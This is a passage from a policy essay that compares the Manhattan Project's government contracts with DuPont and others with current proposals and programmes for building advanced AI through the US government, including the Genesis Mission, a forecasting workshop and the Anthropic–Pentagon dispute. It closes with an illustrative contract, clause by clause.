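The cost also came too late to influence the people who made the decisions. An AEC official who refused longer cooling times in the late 1940s did not have to budget for sick neighbours that year. Taxpayers began paying about forty years later, after most of those officials had retired or died. Anyone who fell ill and died before 1986 probably never knew they could make a claim.

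DuPont's indemnity protected the company against lawsuits but created no way to compensate neighbours who were harmed. The University at least had its fund for injured employees at Los Alamos. In 1990 Congress created fixed payments for people who had lived downwind of the Nevada bomb tests and developed certain cancers, but it did not include Hanford's neighbours. They had to sue contractors whose legal costs the government had promised to pay.

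## Proposals to build advanced AI through government contractors

Since 2024 several authors have proposed that the United States build advanced AI through a project like the Manhattan Project. By advanced AI, most of them mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or beats people at nearly all intellectual work. An AI version of Hanford would be a set of data centres full of specialised chips, and its product would be model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. Most of the people who know how to make such models work for a few frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

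### Five proposals

The proposal with the most official standing came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the industry's supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Groves had wanted much the same priority from his AAA rating.

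Despite its name, the proposal looks more like buying from Mallinckrodt than hiring DuPont, because the companies already have data centres and staff, and the Commission did not propose that the government take over either. The word "acquire" suggests that the government would get at least a copy of the weights, but the Commission did not say whether the companies could keep and sell their own copies. It also did not specify a budget or a type of fee.

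In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both proposed and predicted a government project to build AGI. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the government might deal with the companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or that AI developers and cloud companies might enter a joint venture with the government more or less voluntarily. He did not expect the government simply to seize the companies.

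The comparison with Lockheed leaves open who would own what, because Lockheed assembles the F-35 fighter in a Texas factory owned by the Air Force (a GOCO plant) but owns other factories itself. A joint venture could employ the researchers directly or borrow them from the companies, as the University of Chicago borrowed DuPont's specialists in 1942. Aschenbrenner was much more concerned with preventing theft of the weights than with who would legally own them.

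*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is also mainly about security. They asked what a government-backed project would need to survive Chinese espionage and sabotage, keep control of its own AI, and stop whoever ran it from abusing that power. Their argument bears on contracts mainly because it concerns how data centres are built. If a data centre is hard to secure once it is finished, the government has to set the requirements before construction starts, which it could do as the owner, as at Hanford, or as a customer with strict specifications. The Harrises treat ownership and pay as secondary to security and command.

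Daniel Poneman, Deputy Secretary of Energy from 2009 to 2014, doubts in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the government could simply repeat the Manhattan Project, because private companies already hold most of the technology and are spending heavily on it. But he thinks the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories could help those companies. He traces the laboratories' way of working to DuPont and Union Carbide, and writes that about 14,000 federal officials supervise "(at least theoretically!)" more than 95,000 contractor staff.

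In Poneman's plan, AI companies would bring their projects to the laboratories, which have three of the world's fastest supercomputers and long experience of keeping nuclear secrets. His model is the Idaho National Laboratory, which advises rival companies on new reactor designs and assigns separate teams of scientists to each company's work to prevent leaks. This is compartmentalization again, but here it protects the companies from one another. Each company would keep its intellectual property, presumably including its weights, and laboratory staff would still work for the contractors that run the laboratories. Poneman does not discuss fees. He admits that the laboratories have a weakness, because they have traditionally built supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD planned new AI chips every year.

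The most detailed plan for an institution comes from Benson Pham, who led a student chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a foreign-policy group. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, in the Hamiltonian Journal, proposes a National AGI Consortium chartered by the government and led by industry. Private members would hold a majority on its board and match the federal money, which the government would release as the consortium reached agreed milestones. Independent auditors would check the spending, the Department of Defense would oversee the work, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years.

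Pham cites the government-owned, contractor-operated plants of the Second World War, but his closer model is SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip companies joined in the late 1980s. The companies and the Pentagon each paid half of its $200 million annual budget. Over its life the government contributed about $870 million and the companies $863 million. Like SEMATECH, which could not sell chips, Pham's consortium could not develop its own AGI products. It would speed up electricity connections, share the national laboratories' computers and pay for research that no single company wants to fund, such as safety testing. The companies would still build AGI separately, so the consortium would support the industry rather than serve as a Manhattan Project.

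| Proposal | Who owns the computers | Who owns the weights | Who employs the researchers | Who gets paid what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Open; probably the companies | Open; the government would "acquire" AGI | Presumably the companies | Multiyear contracts; amounts and fees open |
| Aschenbrenner | Open | Open | Open; the companies or a joint venture | Open |
| Gladstone AI | Open | Open | Open | Open |
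| Poneman | The government, for the laboratories' machines | Presumably each company | Laboratory contractors and the companies | Open |
| Hamiltonian Journal | The companies, with access to the laboratories' machines | Presumably each company | Presumably the companies and research institutions | Members match federal money; salaries and fees open |

A proposal can reasonably leave the fee open, as Kellogg and the Army did at first for K-25. But it should make clear who will own the system, as the Army always did for the plutonium, because ownership determines who can use, sell or withhold the system.

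### Soft nationalization

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argue that the government will gradually gain control of frontier AI developers through many separate measures, and may never set up a single project. Their main point is that the government can control a technology without owning it. Officials worried about cyberattacks or Chinese access to AI want a say over particular uses and secrets, but they have little reason to run a company's office software or advertising business.

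Taking ownership of the companies would also be very difficult. Several of the firms behind frontier AI were worth more than $1 trillion each when Cheng and Katzke were writing, so buying one would be enormously expensive. Their AI laboratories were closely tied to the rest of the business, and taking only a laboratory would damage the company's plans and start a long legal fight. The government has easier options, which it can adopt one at a time as new worries arise. It can monitor a developer's daily work, require security checks on staff, restrict who may buy the product, set rules for protecting the weights, direct computing power to particular uses or buy shares.

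Under this view, the companies would keep their computers, weights and employees and continue to earn money from customers, while the government would pay only for what it bought. That would be cheap for taxpayers, but the companies would probably get less protection than the wartime contractors did. For example, if a new regulation required a developer to guard its data centres better, the developer might have to pay for the guards itself.

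Even a frightened government would probably not go from ordinary regulation to full nationalization within a few months. Cost and lawsuits might matter less to officials who believed that the first country with superintelligent AI would dominate all the others, and they might accept almost any expense, as the Army did in 1942. But they would probably face years of smaller scares first, and would use partial controls to deal with them. Soft nationalization could therefore be the early stage of a government project, or it could remove the need for one if the partial controls gave officials what they wanted.

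### A forecast

Cheng and Katzke deliberately avoided giving probabilities. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a workshop where the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to get estimates of some. The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and large AI companies.

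The participants met online for three hours. Each first wrote down forecasts and reasons alone, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organisers showed them data on 35 earlier American innovations. After a discussion, the participants made their final forecasts. This method, called the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), does not require the group to agree.

The question was about the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster, which the organisers called AIR-10. The definition covers only research on better algorithms and model designs, not work on chips or the engineering of large training runs. In principle, someone could test a system by giving some research teams ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022, and others one week with the new system. The system would qualify if judges who did not know which teams had used it rated the two groups'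 results as equally good.

A project counted as government-led if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it chose. The government did not have to own the computers or hold the only copy. Buying a system after a company had built it did not count, though three participants thought the government was more likely to do that.

Assuming that AIR-10 would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035, participants put the probability of a government-led project building it at 34 percent, the average of their median estimates. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. Participants also split the total among five kinds of project.

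| Kind of project | Probability | A doubt that participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One company builds it under a voluntary contract | 9% | The government will not want to pick a winner |
| One government laboratory builds it | 4% | The laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
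| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% | Employees may resign in protest |
| The government compels one company to build it | 3% | Companies are already trying to build it |

These categories do not match the wartime contracts well. The workshop's definition of a government laboratory includes Livermore, which the Department of Energy owns and a private partnership operates. An AI laboratory modelled on Los Alamos would therefore belong in the third row if it did all the work itself. But the report gives the Manhattan Project as an example of the first row, which covers any project with at least two laboratories, whoever owns them. A company working under contract in its own data centre goes in the second row. The workshop therefore gives no separate probability for a GOCO project.

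The forecast also depends on which past cases one considers relevant. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in the organisers' data but only 23 percent of the past breakthroughs in AI. A simple statistical model that weighted all five of their categories equally gave 59 percent. Eight participants raised their overall forecasts partly because of this data, but most did not change them much, and their first estimates explained about 90 percent of the variation in their last ones. The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was only 13 percent, though for the somewhat different question of a government project developing "transformative AI".

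On average, participants' 90 percent ranges ran from 11 to 61 percent. The workshop had only 11 participants, so the difference between the forecasters and the experts could easily be due to chance. The workshop is good evidence that informed people do not rule out a government-led project, but the 34 percent estimate is too uncertain to treat as precise.

Three participants thought that competition with China could push the government to act, one of whom cited the Commission's call for a Manhattan Project. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive before a slow-moving government had a plan. Another four expected the government to leave the lead to private companies, partly because it lacked its own experts. One pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination, not a large sum from Congress. If the government did lead, participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or the intelligence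 agencies would be in charge rather than a civilian department such as Energy.

Some forms of soft nationalization could count as a government-led project under these definitions. In one of the report's examples, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can stop it. In another, companies must by law give the government a copy of any model with certain military abilities. Neither would count alone, but together they could. The government might then have a project by the workshop's definition without signing an operating contract.

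### The Genesis Mission

The United States has so far tried something closer to Poneman's idea. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which the order called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission, led by the Department of Energy, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, by linking supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one system, the American Science and Security Platform.

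Genesis centres on 17 national laboratories, some of which, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, began in the Manhattan Project. The government owns all 17, and contractors run all but one. Laboratory staff lead the mission's five teams and its platform, according to *Genesis Mission*, a presentation from the Idaho laboratory (Myshatyn, 2026). The government added AI research to institutions that already had contracts, so it did not have to build new sites or choose new operators.

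In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). Such memorandums normally record a plan to cooperate and do not commit either side to pay. Some of the companies were already working with the department's laboratories. OpenAI's models were in use across the laboratory system, and Amazon's cloud business was developing AI tools with the Idaho laboratory. FedScoop reported that Radical AI, a New York company with no existing project, negotiated changes to its memorandum to suit its speciality.

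Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called Genesis "a different kind of government business partnership", according to GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The department also funds research through Genesis. The first awards, in December 2025, totaled $320 million and went largely to the national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). The department then held a $293 million competition for research teams. Large teams had to include a private partner, and companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, laboratories or non-profits did.

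These awards use "other transactions" (OTs), federal agreements that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. In the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, the main agreement covers the funding and the partners divide the intellectual property in a separate project agreement, so who owns a new model could vary from one project to the next. DuPont's Hanford contract, by contrast, gave the government every invention made at the plant.

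Companies also contribute to the mission through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February 2026 and which RTI International, a research institute, runs on its behalf. By July it had 41 members from industry, non-profits and philanthropy, in addition to the laboratories and five nuclear-weapons sites. That month, the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in promised support, including cloud computing, access to AI models, staff expertise and some direct funding.

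In October the White House announced another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, counts 11 contributors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. These total $2 billion, so the other six companies presumably promised the remaining $400 million. Nvidia is spreading its share over five years and several programmes, including university research and quantum computing.

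Unlike DuPont, a company that donates computing credits bears the cost itself. That cost may be well below the donation's advertised value, because a credit is worth its retail price to the user but costs the company only what it takes to run the machines. Credits also don't guarantee that a machine will be available, since the same companies sell computing time to paying customers. Constantin notes that it is unclear how they will reserve capacity for scientists.

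The donors may still benefit. Scientists who learn to use one company's models may persuade their laboratories to buy them later, and a company that helps build the national platform will know what the government needs. Carbide gained a similar advantage by running K-25. Pham's complaint that Genesis has no way to bring in private companies is therefore too strong, although the consortium does not finance data centres or power lines on the scale he wants.

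The companies keep control of their frontier models. Under the published arrangements, the government does not decide when OpenAI or Google trains a new model and does not acquire the weights, so Genesis is not a government-led project by the workshop's definition. But the department's language has become more ambitious. In October 2026 it chose 18 more projects to advance what it called "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

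The Genesis Mission's funding is less settled. The White House announced its funding plans in July in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, written shortly before the team awards, found that most of the money for the first two rounds came from the department's regular budget, including programmes already under way. Some scientists therefore had reason to worry that Genesis would take money from other research. In a November interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

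Genesis had expanded to more than a dozen federal agencies by October 2026, but it began with an executive order, which a later president could cancel. Gil said in June that the mission would last only if Congress spent more on science and passed a bipartisan law establishing it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

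## Does the Manhattan contracting model fit AI?

The wartime contracts depended on conditions that no lawyer could write into them, including a world war and a product with only one buyer. Anyone who wants to build advanced AI the same way has to show that enough of those conditions still hold. None of the recent proposals sets out the whole argument, but it needs roughly seven premises:

1. The government can own the assets that decide who has the technology.
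2. The government is the main customer.
3. Companies will accept little profit and give up their patents.
4. A small public staff can supervise experts who know more than it does.
5. Secrecy is feasible and worth its cost.
6. The government can legitimately use emergency powers without a declared war.
7. The arrangement makes dangerous work safer.

If all seven premises are true, there is a good case for hiring frontier AI developers to build the most capable systems in government-owned plants, on terms like those of 1942. Some matter more than others. If the government is not the main customer, it can still own a plant, but it will have to pay developers more for their help. If the arrangement does not make the work safer, the project might be a bad idea even if it succeeds.

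### Premise 1: owning the computers and the weights

Nobody else had a plutonium plant in 1942, so the government could own the only one by paying for it. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nuclear weapons and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, both require finite physical inputs. For AI these are mostly chips and electricity, which a government can count and buy. A government that owned enough of them would strongly influence who trained the largest models.

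Private companies have a long head start, however. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to Bloomberg's count in Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) divides the same spending into $1.3 trillion of lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's commitments alone had passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the total a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, as the total includes consumer gadgets and content licences. Some of Meta's leases run for 30 years.

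The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of what the American economy produced in 1945. The same share today would be around $280 billion, less than a tenth of the five companies' commitments. But the government would need only one site large enough to train a leading model, so it would not have to outspend the whole industry. A DX priority rating could put its chip orders ahead of everyone else's.

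The weights are harder to control than the computers. Stealing plutonium from Hanford would have meant carrying away kilograms of a dangerous metal and leaving the plant's stock short by that amount, whereas a thief can copy weights without removing the original, and the owner may never notice. Weights also lose their value quickly. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, while a developer's best model may be out of date within a year. The government would therefore need rights to the training code, data and methods and, most of all, the people who could produce the next model.

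Poneman, who wants the Department of Energy to do more in AI, concedes that governments can no longer hope to monopolise the technology, but they may not need a monopoly. If the government had one secure site and owned a model somewhat better than anyone else's, it could use the model for defence or keep it off the market, and ownership would give it the right to decide. This control would be much weaker than the Army's control of plutonium and would last only as long as the model's lead.

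### Premise 2: the main customer

DuPont could not sell Hanford's plutonium to anyone else, and the Army decided how much it wanted and when. AI developers have many customers besides the government. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The contract it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), which is little more than its average daily revenue in that quarter.

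In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that this kind of difference in political economy invalidates the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project, because greed and risky finance now drive the dangerous technology. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock-market crash. Groves could have stopped work at Hanford by paying for what the Army had ordered, but a president who stopped the AI boom might cause a recession.

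Tooze is writing about the whole industry, though, and cancelling one government AI site would do much less damage. Defenders of the model can also point out that DuPont kept its commercial business while it ran Hanford, so a developer could sell chatbots while it ran a government data centre. The government might be the only lawful customer for some models, such as one built to break foreign codes.

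An AI company would find it harder to separate its government work from its commercial work than DuPont did. DuPont's nylon sales did not depend on reactor physics, but an AI developer would use many of the same researchers and methods for the government's model and its own. Every month its best people spent on the government's model would help its competitors. The government could still be a developer's customer on these terms, but it would have to compete with the developer's own commercial prospects.

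### Premise 3: profit, patents and control

Much of the wartime record supports this premise. DuPont took a fee of one dollar, the University of California took no fee, and Union Carbide's fee was tiny compared with its sales. AI companies have also been generous, at least if the computing credits they promised to the Genesis Mission are valued at retail prices.

The bomb was a side job for DuPont and Carbide. DuPont's stockholders made their money from nylon, paint and explosives, and the company gave up patents in a field it did not want to enter. An AI developer's investors put in money because they expect profits from future models. If the developer built those models for the government for a one-dollar fee and kept no rights in them, it would give up the profits they invested for.

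The size of the fee may matter less than this suggests. Fortune reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a contract that repaid all its costs and added even a small fee would produce a better operating result than its ordinary business. Investors tolerate such losses because they expect to own something valuable later, and the weights and patents are a large part of that.

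DuPont's engineers could move to Hanford on their usual salaries, but many AI researchers also hold shares in their employer. A government auditor who allowed their salaries would not normally allow a payment to make up for shares that failed to rise. Directors also have to consider stockholders. Anthropic's board has more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. If the government took a developer's property by force, the Constitution would require just compensation, and a court might have to put a price on a model that did not exist yet.

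The Army's standard patent clause suggests a compromise. It let companies keep a licence to use their inventions outside atomic energy, and a similar clause could let a developer sell products based on what it learned at a government site. An indemnity might also attract developers more than any fee. DuPont wanted one because an accident could have ruined the company, and a developer that fears lawsuits over catastrophic misuse of its model has the same reason to want one.

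Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over having a say in how the military used its product, which DuPont never asked for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the second day.

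On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The restrictions also covered other companies' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority thought the department had ample support for its view of the risk.

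On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Five weeks later the outcome was still open. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

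The Pentagon has a serious argument that a supplier should not set military policy. The argument would be stronger under a GOCO contract, because the government would own the model. But Anthropic was willing to lose a government contract over two limits on use, which suggests that a generous fee would not settle every disagreement. DuPont suffered no consequences when it first turned the Army down. After this dispute, a developer has to consider that it could lose the Pentagon's business and some of its other customers if negotiations fail. Some developers may give in, and others may avoid defence work altogether.

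### Premise 4: a small staff of supervisors

*The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for this premise. In its account, the Army built and guarded the secret cities so that scientists could make the breakthroughs. Officials who provide such conditions do not need to understand the science as well as the people they supervise. The record seems to support this, since both the Manhattan District and the AEC supervised contractors many times their own size.

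That comparison leaves out the Met Lab, which checked DuPont's reactor physics. The Army could manage with few technical staff of its own because it paid university physicists to review DuPont's work.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the Met Lab. Competing developers know enough to review each other's models, but each would learn the other's secrets and could use a veto to slow a rival down. The national laboratories could review models without that conflict, though they have little experience of training the largest ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. The NSA is not a good example of a small staff, however, because tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters,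 though most of them presumably do other work.

The government could pay for a new reviewing laboratory, and a few hundred good people might be enough. Its reviewers would sometimes be wrong, as the Chicago physicists were when they opposed the extra channels that later rescued B Reactor from xenon poisoning. Hanford benefited from having two groups of experts who could argue and an official who could settle their arguments quickly. A small public staff can fill the official's role, but only if somebody else supplies the second group of experts.

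### Premise 5: secrecy and the cryptography request

In 2026 the government tried to contain an AI discovery using something like its wartime approach. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. The NSA also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

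This compartmentalization relied on a request. The secret held for months, which is good evidence that companies and the government can still keep one. The delay probably gave the NSA time to prepare its advice to companies before it warned the public in December. But Groves could have put the rule in a contract and sent inspectors to enforce it. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

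On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. If two companies could make such discoveries separately, a third probably can, and it may be in China. Intelligence officials also worried that China might steal the work. The Soviet spies at Los Alamos had to memorise or copy out what they learned, whereas someone who stole a capable model could use it to repeat the research.

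Too much secrecy would also have defeated its purpose, because banks and hospitals have to replace weak encryption and will not do it unless someone tells them it is weak. Hanford did not raise this problem in 1944, since its existence did not require anyone to replace equipment.

Secrecy also makes it harder for employees to object. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent. Szilard's July 1945 petition supports this. In it, seventy Met Lab scientists asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published surrender terms. They had to send the petition through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

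The premise is reasonable for a narrow set of secrets, such as model weights or a dangerous finding that defenders need a few months to prepare for. It is much weaker for a whole research programme. Developers learn about failures from one another's published work, and a rule that prevented this would repeat the mistake that left Oak Ridge's engineers ignorant of slow neutrons.

### Premise 6: emergency powers without a war

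The basic GOCO arrangement did not require a declared war. Congress authorised it for munitions plants in the summer of 1940, about seventeen months before the United States entered the Second World War. DuPont agreed to build Savannah River in 1950, during the Korean War, which Congress never declared.

Some of the unusual terms also have peacetime versions. DuPont's unlimited indemnity relied on the First War Powers Act. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the President authorise similar promises for unusually hazardous defence work during a national emergency, which Presidents can declare without a war. But they cannot simply take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the nation's steel mills, even to keep them running during the Korean War. Congress had given him other ways to deal with the strike.

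People can have good reason to distrust a power even when it is lawful. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks officials handled the encryption problem well. Even if they did, developers cannot plan around secret rules, and voters cannot object to them. Anthropic similarly complains in its petition that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress had required.

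Supporters of emergency powers can reply that AI may move faster than Congress. That is a good reason for Congress to act before an emergency, as it did in 1940. The legislators Stimson briefed in 1944 learned of the Manhattan Project too late to have much choice. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026), two specialists in nuclear policy, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks for it. A public law would not remove every objection to a government AI project, but without such a law, the project would depend on powers that a court or the next president could take away.

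### Premise 7: does the arrangement make the work safer?

Government money paid for a good deal of caution at Hanford. The Army bought an enormous site far from large towns, and DuPont could add channels to its reactors without worrying about the cost. A company racing its competitors to market might have done neither. A government AI project could also let a developer delay a dangerous model without losing customers to a rival.

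The iodine releases show a drawback of this model. The government put producing plutonium quickly ahead of storing the fuel longer, which would have reduced the releases, and the indemnity meant that neither DuPont nor GE paid for the harm.

An indemnity covers most of what an accident would cost a contractor, and a cost-plus contract covers most of what the contractor would spend to prevent one. A contractor with both has almost no financial reason to be either careful or careless, so its conduct depends on its engineers' standards, its reputation and its orders. It can easily get extra equipment, because the customer pays, but not extra time, because the customer sets the deadline.

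Without an indemnity, a developer would have more reason to worry about moderate accidents. It would have little more reason to worry about a catastrophe that cost many times what the company was worth, because bankruptcy would limit its losses. The indemnity therefore probably reduces caution about the worst outcomes less than it first appears to.

Military urgency may do more to weaken limits on AI's risks. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that officials who present AI as a national-security necessity end up accepting weaker limits, and that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems. Deadlines can also outlast the reasons for them. The Army hurried because of Germany, but the work did not slow down when Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test explosion.

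The premise that a government project would be safer than a commercial race is the hardest to accept as it stands. A government project could be safer if the government were willing to wait, but the wartime contracts gave nobody outside the project the power to delay it.

### Gibbons's critique and the defence of the analogy

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that researchers have counted at least fifty other analogies for AI, but that this one has become dominant. She thinks writers have given too little attention to three parts of it: who commands the technology, how people keep it safe, and how the Manhattan Project framing affects policy. She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a race would not allow that time.

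Gibbons compares the President's sole authority to order a nuclear launch with the power of chief executives such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Amodei to decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. She finds the analogy helpful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. It breaks down because a bomb kills when a government uses it, while a released model may do harm later, when used by people its developer has never met.

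Hanford's contract did not need to address this problem because the plutonium went to a single customer. An AI contract would have to address it unless the model never left the site. Moving the decision from a chief executive to the President would not solve it, since one person would still decide. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with the President's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on it.

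On the other side, Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found those reasons eerily similar to the arguments of today's AI developers, and he concludes that people will very probably build superintelligent AI if it is feasible. One case is not enough to establish that, but the similarity of motives is real and does not depend on plutonium and software being alike.

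The same reasoning is the best argument for studying the contracts. The Army had to persuade a few organisations to do dangerous work that nobody could price, using knowledge that the government lacked. A government AI project would face the same problem. The analogy is useful for working out what such a contract has to settle, but it is a poor guide to how fast the work should go or whether the government should start it.

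### One contract, clause by clause

Suppose Congress authorises the Department of Energy to hire a developer to train and run one very capable model at a new site. The site costs $40 billion to build and equip and $10 billion a year to run for three years, for a total of $70 billion. These figures are illustrative.

| Clause | Wartime term | Term for the AI project | Does the old term carry over? |
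|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work | A letter contract, with full terms later | A letter contract that already settles ownership, use and liability | Mostly |
| Site and equipment | The government owns them | The same, with money for replacement chips | Yes |
| Results | DuPont promised no amount of plutonium | The developer follows an agreed plan but guarantees no level of ability | Yes |
| Pay | Costs plus a fixed fee, which was one dollar for DuPont | Costs plus $600 million | The fixed fee does; the dollar fails |
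| Product and inventions | The government owned everything made or invented at Hanford | The government owns the weights; the developer keeps its older methods and may sell approved uses of new ones | Needs changing |
| Use of the product | DuPont had no say | Congress sets limits before anyone signs | Fails |
| Technical review | The Met Lab had to agree to major decisions | A separate laboratory approves each large training run | Yes, with a new reviewer |
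| Secrecy | People learned only what their task required | The same for weights and dangerous findings, but safety problems go to every site | Needs changing |
| Liability | The government paid for almost everything | The developer pays the first $600 million | Needs changing |
| Replacing the operator | The government kept the plant and most of the staff | The government keeps the site and tries to keep the staff | Doubtful |

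The fee is a little under 1 percent of the estimate, close to what Stone and Webster earned at Oak Ridge. Auditors would have most trouble with research that improves both the government's model and the developer's commercial ones. As a simple rule, the government could repay only work that assigned staff do on the site's own computers, and pay for older methods through a separate licence. It would have to drop the wartime salary limit. It could offer researchers cash in place of the growth in their shares, though the two sides would surely argue about the amount.

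DuPont's licence to the government is a good model for the developer's older methods, because it covered only that plant and only national defence. Rights to new methods are harder to divide, because the developer would want to use the methods in its commercial models at once, and the government would want to know first whether they were dangerous. The contract could give the reviewing laboratory 60 days to object. If it raised no objection, the developer would be free to use them.

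Anthropic tried to limit the military's use of its models through its own terms. That would not work here, because the government would own the weights and could run them without the developer's help. Congress would have to write any ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance into the law that authorised the project. If Congress declined, the developer would at least know that before signing. The contract should also say that the government will not treat a refusal to sign or renew as evidence of a supply-chain risk. This promise would give only partial protection, because a determined official could look for other grounds.

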